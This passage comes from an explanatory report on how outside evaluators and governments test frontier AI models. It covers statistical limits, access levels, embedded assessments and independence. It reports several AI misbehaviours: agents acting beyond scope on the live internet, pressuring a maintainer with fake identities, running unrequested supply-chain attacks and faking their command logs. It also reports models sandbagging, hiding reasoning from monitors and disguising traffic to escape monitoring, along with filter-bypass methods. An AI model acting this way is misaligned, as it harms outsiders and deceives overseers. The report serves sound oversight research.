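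Finally, the developer can comment. It may know that the testers' set-up held the model back, or that they misread a result, but it also has a product to sell. After UK AISI published a worrying result in December 2026, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the product had launched with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI was disputing only how far the result applied to the released product.

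UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test environment, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### What ten attempts can show

A single genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability under the test conditions. Estimating how reliably it succeeds takes many more attempts.

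If a model completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate per attempt runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below about 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 65%, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The model might therefore succeed only occasionally or most of the time.

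The interval for the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 is 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the improvement could be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did.

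Failures give weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. The highest success rate still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. (This is a one-sided bound, since the lower end is obviously zero.) An attacker who can keep trying would be quite happy with less. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would get in at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

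Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. The median attempt by a recent OpenAI model on UK AISI's hardest network cost $168, so 299 attempts would cost around $50,000, which a government can afford. But all 299 would share the same tools, instructions and token limit. If one of these was limiting the model's performance, repeating the test would only make the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

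A failed test may reveal little about what a model can do. Mythos Preview first failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result didn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment. UK AISI rightly cautioned about this at the time.

In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reported that the abilities observed in the OpenAI model did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On December 1, UK AISI announced that the same model had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

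Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 out of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above 78% (again a one-sided bound at 95% confidence).

The two evaluations don't strictly contradict each other, because "hardened" may have meant different things and the testers may have used different versions and budgets. But anyone who took Irregular's sentence as the limit of what Astra could do would have badly underestimated it.

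A configuration error in the simulated network's router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The successful runs therefore show that the models can take over such a network from a position inside it, without login details, but not that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

### Finding holes in safeguards

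When testers attack a developer's safeguards, a successful attack gives firmer evidence than an unsuccessful one. The American and British institutes tested a model together in 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In 2025 both also worked on the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the companies gave them unusually deep access.

OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its protections against biological misuse, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on the subject. It also switched off individual protections during testing so the testers could examine the others separately. Between May and August 2025 the two teams met roughly once a week, and the testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI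 enforced its policies or trained its filters. Several concerned how the product was put together, which sometimes let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

CAISI focused on the security of ChatGPT Agent. It found two weaknesses that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI quickly fixed both weaknesses.

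At Anthropic, testers used misleading text to make a filter classify requests as acceptable, and disguised harmful requests so that the filter did not detect them. They also built software that automatically turned weak attacks into stronger ones. Anthropic patched or redesigned the affected protections, but in September 2025 it was still working on improvements in response to a recent automated attack.

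These findings are about as reliable as test results can be. The developer could reproduce the weakness, and the testers could repeat the attack after the fix to see whether it still worked. Estimating how many weaknesses remained is much harder.

One approach is to measure how much effort the next successful attack takes, which is more informative than reporting that testers have stopped finding problems. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack, one that works across many harmful requests, then required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one.

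The effort needed to break a model's safeguards can be measured only for attacks known at the time of testing. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal attacks against the best-defended systems.

The testers knew how the safeguards worked and could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, so they found some failures that an outsider would struggle to find. This level of access is ideal for fixing failures, but it makes the number found a poor estimate of the danger from ordinary attackers.

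### An accident that measured a tendency

In July 2026 UK AISI learned something about how models behave from a test designed to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The test involved seven models and 122 attempts. The models could download tools from the internet, and the testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block harmful hacking.

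In 10 of the attempts, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several cases came close to causing it.

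Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 attempts (about 3%). Intervals for these rates should not be calculated as before, because that method assumes that the attempts are independent. These were not, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

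The set-up also contributed, because mistakes in the instructions for a number of attempts made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. The incident therefore shows that the models can behave like this, but provides very little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers (Willison's *Incident Report*, 2026). UK AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough. Nobody was monitoring the attempts as they ran. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped everything within about an hour.

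The institute has since tightened its controls, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Testing offline protects outsiders but is less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Offline tests may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

In September the institute published a test of this behaviour. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking task and watched what the model did next. The cyber classifiers were off, but all the targets were simulated.

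Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports tests in which Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

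OpenAI's own tests appear to point the other way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both results could be correct. A model might behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming but worse when it has failed a hacking task several times and attacking an outsider looks like the way to complete it. An average over 54,000 tasks can hide a problem in a rare situation, and a test built to provoke bad behaviour doesn't measure how often customers will see it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

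UK AISI's method also depends on knowing what to look for. The institute drew on past incidents to choose which temptations to build into the simulation. It says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an open problem.

### Too few days

Testers often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, the standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

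Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so SecureBio's six calendar days would have fitted only three such runs one after another. Testers with enough computers can do many runs at once, but they lose more time when they notice a problem, such as a badly configured router or a model that cheated, and have to fix the test and start again. A rushed tester may skip this, or settle for the first set of tools that works. The test is then likely to underestimate what the model can do, which benefits a developer that wants to release it.

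Testing after release allows more time, but it comes too late to influence the launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* made this point about Claude Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI did not receive before its release. Later testing can still find problems, but people may already be using the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a closed test environment. Despite the testers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

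A model that realises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so evaluation awareness makes failures harder to interpret. It casts little doubt on successes, since recognising a test isn't enough to let a model take over a network.

OpenAI's system card reports that Astra could underperform in this way without detection. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do these things but not that it tends to. Still, they make reading the chain of thought a less reliable way to check whether the model was trying when a failure looks suspicious.

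Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. A government that accepts this can worry less about systematic sandbagging today, but it would need new evidence for each generation of models.

The effect on tests of a model's tendencies is more serious. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it believes a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the rate that the testers observe is

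(1 − a) × r

If r were 20% and a were 90%, both illustrative values, testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of runs. A set of ten runs would show no misbehaviour 82% of the time. More runs would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 20%.

Awareness can also inflate the result, because a model that suspects a simulation might attack after concluding that nobody can get hurt. In that case, the 29.2% figure for Astra would be too high. UK AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of that result and said only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. In the July incident, the targets were real, but the agent may at times have thought they were part of the exercise. The institute could not determine in its first report what the agent had believed.

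Nobody has a good measurement of how often models recognise tests without saying so. OpenAI counts cases in which a model's written reasoning mentions being graded or monitored, but this misses cases in which the model doesn't write it down. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that the field is losing the ability to test models when they believe nobody is watching.

### The test and the world outside it

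Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. Its computers had automated protection, but there was no security team to respond, and the testers had turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these caveats, most of which UK AISI had already pointed out.

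Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, which would make those real networks easier to attack. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

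UK AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it said that a person steering the models might improve the results.

Safeguards create another gap between the test and ordinary use. A test with the safeguards off estimates what could happen if someone stole the weights or got around the filters, while a test with them on estimates what a customer could do. One result can't substitute for the other. A reader who sees only "the model hacked a company network" may assume that any subscriber could make it do so. A company could also respond to a finding about the unprotected model by praising its filters, which that test did not examine.

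Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the settings and checking whether the result changes, as UK AISI did when it rewrote Astra's instructions. This requires more runs, which take time that testers lack.

### Is it the same model?

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. Mythos Preview's results changed within about a month because UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. A government that tests a checkpoint in March and sees a product with the same name in May has to find out whether the product uses that checkpoint.

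Evaluators can answer part of this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights would almost certainly produce a different one. With a standard 256-bit hash, the chance that two given different files match by accident is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two that match on purpose.

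When the test begins, someone would compute the hash of the weights under test, and both sides would record it. After release, someone would compute the hash of the weights of the model customers are using. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the weights, because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

The weak point is the "someone". A tester who uses a model remotely sees only its answers, and can't tell whether the hash belongs to the file that produced them. A dishonest developer could send the correct string while running something else. To rule this out, a person or a device that the government trusts would have to compute the hash on the machines that run the model, both during the test and afterwards. (That requires access to the company's systems, which has costs of its own.)

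A mismatch is less informative than a match. Further training changes the hash, whether it makes the model more dangerous or fixes a problem that the testers found. Storing the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run also changes the hash, though this may hardly affect the model's behaviour. The hash does not show how large a change was. The developer would have to explain the change, and the testers might have to repeat some runs to see whether it mattered.

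A match shows only that the weights are the same. The developer may still have weakened the filters around the model, changed the standing instructions it receives with every request, or given it new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. The developer may also let the model work for longer, which can change what it is able to do, according to UK AISI's evidence. The developer could record hashes of the filters, instructions and tool settings too, but companies may update these often, and each update would break the match.

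A matching hash also does not prevent the developer from running other versions. A company could serve the tested weights to the public while using a later, more capable checkpoint internally, and every hash it had agreed to report would still be correct.

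## What does access to a company's systems, records and staff add, and what does it put at risk?

OpenAI fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch and said outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account.

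A few more days with the right version would probably have settled that question. But it wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI monitors the AI agents working inside the company, or how long alarms go unread. The company's systems, records and staff could show this, but an outsider with access to them will probably also come across secrets unrelated to safety.

### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to evaluate it.

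| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Conclusions it supports | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | Standing instructions and tools, outline of training data, company statements about its own tests, safeguard performance | At least 20 | Basic assurance; obvious weaknesses | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
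| AL2 | AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, filter responses | AL1, plus detailed tool settings and test methods | At least 20 | More reliable estimates of capability; targeted attacks on safeguards | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus the model's internal activity and full access to its filters | AL2, plus breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, safety datasets, staff access rules | More than 20 | Probably the most accurate risk assessment | Very large jumps in capability; releases that depend on the result; cases where privacy tools make deep access safe |

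Further training on the evaluator's own examples can bring out an ability that a model normally hides behind refusals. Output probabilities save a lot of sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a tester who can see the probabilities can calculate directly how likely that answer is. (This works less well when the model could word the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways.)

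AL3 covers the model's internal activity. By studying this activity in openly published models, researchers have found harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried this on a closed commercial model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within companies' reach, but testers often get less than AL1. SecureBio, for example, had four days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the minimum time.

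The labels have no agreed meaning yet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows them but puts the model's raw written reasoning and standing instructions in AL2 instead of AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" would still have to list what the evaluator would get.

### Claims that no model test can check

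OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not catch them, because OpenAI wasn't running those monitors on that kind of test. The example comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance.

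The percentage may have been accurate, but it offered little reassurance, because a small unmonitored share can contain the most dangerous work. To check the claim, an evaluator would ask what OpenAI counted as traffic and which rules determine whether an agent's work goes to a strong monitor, a weak one or none. She could then run harmless test traffic through the live system and see whether it appeared in the monitoring records.

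Evaluators can check a company's claims about how it responds to incidents against records of when a monitor raised an alarm, who reviewed it and what they did. Anthropic took about four months to discover that its model had applied for a visa. Its logs could show whether the monitors missed the application or raised an alarm that nobody read. Anthropic would need a better monitor in the first case and more reviewers in the second.

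Claims about internal use depend on what the company allows its AI agents to do. Anthropic reports that it runs only some of its agents in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. An evaluator could compare a list of the agents outside the sandboxes with a list of those that can reach model weights or start training runs. She could also test whether an agent can obtain passwords or computing power that nobody gave it.

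Staff can explain things the records leave out, such as which rules everybody ignores. But they may hold back if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a major reason was a memo about weak security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, and a spokeswoman told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, but an employee deciding how much to tell a visitor might well think of the case.

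Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend combining all three sources, so that evaluators can compare what the policy requires with what the system does and what staff say happens. This also makes deception harder, because a company would have to keep its documents, software and employees' accounts consistent.

### Testing safety claims one at a time

A developer that calls its models safe is usually relying on several claims at once, and Apollo Research wants outsiders to check them separately. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which evaluators examine checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs, because it thinks tests of the finished model will not be enough to find scheming. (Scheming means covertly working against the developer's intentions.)

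Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this approach at OpenAI. The team will ask whether training encourages models to subvert the developer's control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens while staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. To answer the first question, evaluators can look at what the training tasks reward. To answer the third, they need records of real internal work.

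Separating the questions helps because one safety measure can fail while the others hold. During part of o3's training at OpenAI, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester who saw only the finished model would have missed the rise. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

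Checking a developer's claims one by one can miss important matters about which it made no claim. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with declarations that were correct but incomplete. Apollo Research partly avoids this by choosing its own questions, though it still depends on OpenAI for the models and records it needs to answer them.

### Inside four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, shared private information about how they used them, and answered a detailed questionnaire.

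METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but did not report that any agent had done so.

The most concrete evidence came from one METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of its monitoring systems. Traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was identified by a setting that an agent could change to make the traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, which made it much less likely to reach a monitor. A bug also left subagents (helpers that an agent starts for itself) unmonitored. Simple tricks reliably got past the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to spot the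 problem with the setting.

METR did no such work inside the other three companies, so for their live systems it relied largely on what they told it. Even at Anthropic, the published account mentions no check of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic may look worse than the others simply because it gave an outside evaluator access, so ranking the companies by their number of known flaws would penalise the most open one.

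### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. They were going to have two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six. They asked how the company had assembled its data, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts, which would have been harder to arrange from outside.

The investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. One of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored their test worked. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used a technique for faking the record of their own commands and results. The agents would have deceived an evaluator who trusted those logs.

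The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers (the isolated environments the agents worked in) had reset or runs had ended early. If runs that went badly wrong were more likely to end early, the missing activity could be worse than the rest, and the investigators could not rule this out from the transcripts alone.

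The team also had far too much to read, roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Greenblatt said afterwards that the results often contained mistakes or left out key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' report also acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

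The inquiry was still worth doing because it gave outsiders an account of the agents' reasoning and cooperation not written by OpenAI alone, and showed why transcripts need checking against other evidence. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

### Seven choices in an embedded assessment

Both inquiries were short and narrow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven choices for embedded assessments and recommend that developers start hosting them now.

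| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at first, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work; reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously, with flexible visits as a stopgap |
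| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
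| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board or similar body, government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually government if the problem remains |

The case for keeping evaluators on site continuously is that companies change their models and monitoring all the time, so findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay could also check that a repair still worked months later. The objections are that few people are qualified to do the work, and that those who share an office with a company for a year may come to see things its way. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that off-site colleagues of the evaluators periodically review the findings.

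A continuous presence also provides some of the surprise of unannounced visits, because the evaluator can ask for the previous day's logs at any time. Unannounced visits to AI companies would be awkward to arrange from scratch, since a visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and perhaps an escort.

The paper is less convincing on exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators published. It mentions them as a way to reassure nervous companies. If ten companies hosted assessments, four assessments went badly and three of those companies withdrew, the public would see six good reports and one bad one, and a good report would no longer mean very much. Companies could instead have the right to correct errors and publish a reply, which the paper also suggests.

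### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside reviewers ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. On September 12 Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who has far less access than an employee, and still fall short of its chief executive's pledge.

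Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an outside reviewer. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days if they all work full time, compared with 15 for METR's visit to Anthropic. METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run.

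Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internal activity, will analyse models during training.

OpenAI said the access covers some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more than most outside testers have had, but it is still partial, and each assessor gets a different selection. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement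 that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Access to staff falls furthest short of the pledge. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to freely. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about safety may not want the company to know about that conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

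OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more people and request official statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the programme, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its obligations under the accord and did not mention the September pledge.

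He seems right about the commitment. An employee wouldn't usually need permission to talk to most colleagues or be barred from reading their messages. The programme might grow into what Altman described, and a sensible test will be whether access widens when the first agreements end.

### Who pays, and who approves the report

An evaluator can depend on a company for access and repeat invitations as well as money. METR discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free model access and computing credits. The credits matter when the analysis is as expensive as it was in the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo Research keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. This addresses individual conflicts of interest, but the organisation still needs the company to invite it back.

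Other business with the developer can create a bigger conflict. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell Claude-based services to large companies, so a harsh review might hurt its own sales. It may still do careful work, and a firm of its size can supply more staff than a small non-profit. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, whom it will help to debug models and improve alignment. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps build a system is not well placed to judge it independently.

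The right to publish is probably the best practical test of an evaluator's independence. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In exchange, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about the results. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI objected to anything in it.

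Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds the records needed for one of the four questions, readers should at least learn that the question remains open. This right falls short of the full editorial control that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. They also recommend a note wherever a redaction affects a conclusion.

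### When the resident evaluator is a government

Some industries already have government inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant, and the main federal regulator of national banks has a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors' authority comes from law, so a bank can't remove them for writing an unfavorable report. A resident government evaluator at an AI company would have similar authority only if Congress or another legislature granted it.

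Government evaluators with access to a company's systems, records and staff could check what the company already tells the authorities. California requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Evaluators who could see the logs could tell whether a summary left out a serious incident. They could also use classified information about real attackers, and warn agencies quickly if they found something urgent.

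But companies and their staff would have more to fear from a government. An engineer who admits a mistake to METR may embarrass her employer, while the same admission to an official might start an investigation. An intelligence agency such as the NSA might also have its own uses for what its evaluator learned. Rules that make evaluators wait before joining a competitor would not prevent this, because the evaluator would take that knowledge back to the agency that sent her.

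An inspector from another country's government would cause even more difficulty. The White House has already interrupted British testing of American models, and it would have more reason to object to British officials sitting beside a company's engineers. A civilian body legally required to keep its findings from intelligence agencies would ease some of these worries, but only if companies believed it would still do so in a crisis.

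### What a company could lose

Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of different kinds of access. Their matrix covers theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. It also covers use of the model to cause harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes little.

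Permission to change the model's internals has the largest number of high risk ratings, including those for tampering and bypassed safeguards. Permission to read the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary questioning has one of the lowest overall risk ratings, but it is still rated high for bypassed safeguards. It is rated medium for theft because a competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers. Stolen or forgotten logins make every other risk worse.

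In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the report's other examples don't involve evaluators, and some of its threats are theoretical. Its ratings are indicative judgments based on existing research and discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how strictly evaluators must protect its secrets. The report nevertheless argues for secure access instead of blanket restriction.

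The matrix deals mainly with access to models, data and computers. It has no row for conversations with staff or for internal messages, and it omits government regulators. But a visitor who spends months in an office may learn which research ideas worked and which failed, and would still know this after moving to another company. Much of the oversight in this section requires monitoring logs and interviews but not permission to alter a model, so companies could often allow it without granting the most dangerous access in the matrix.

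Companies also take on legal risk. A court could order them to hand over an evaluator's notes on an AI incident, as an American court did with a security consultant's report on a breach at the bank Capital One. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in the week the company announced its assessors, makes this a practical concern. Some of this risk is unavoidable, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company wouldn't reassure outsiders.

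### Protecting secrets, and what it costs the evaluator

The simplest protection is to have the evaluator work in a room the developer controls. She uses the developer's laptop, copies nothing, and lets the developer screen any notes before they leave the room. Lawyers in patent cases already read an opponent's source code under similar rules. This form of managed access makes many sensitive records easier to share, but the evaluator loses her usual tools and may be unable to recheck the evidence after she leaves. The developer can also see which files she opens, so it may guess what she suspects before she has finished looking. She needs an agreed rule that lets the screeners remove trade secrets but not unfavorable findings.

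Vetting and cooling-off periods protect the confidential information that evaluators remember. Senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar ban on joining a rival AI company would reassure developers, but it would discourage some of the few people with the right skills from becoming evaluators.

For tests of the model itself, a developer can give evaluators deep access through a controlled connection while keeping the weights on its own servers. Evaluators can then study the model's internal activity without being able to take a copy. However, they can do only what the connection allows, and they have to trust that they are testing the promised model.

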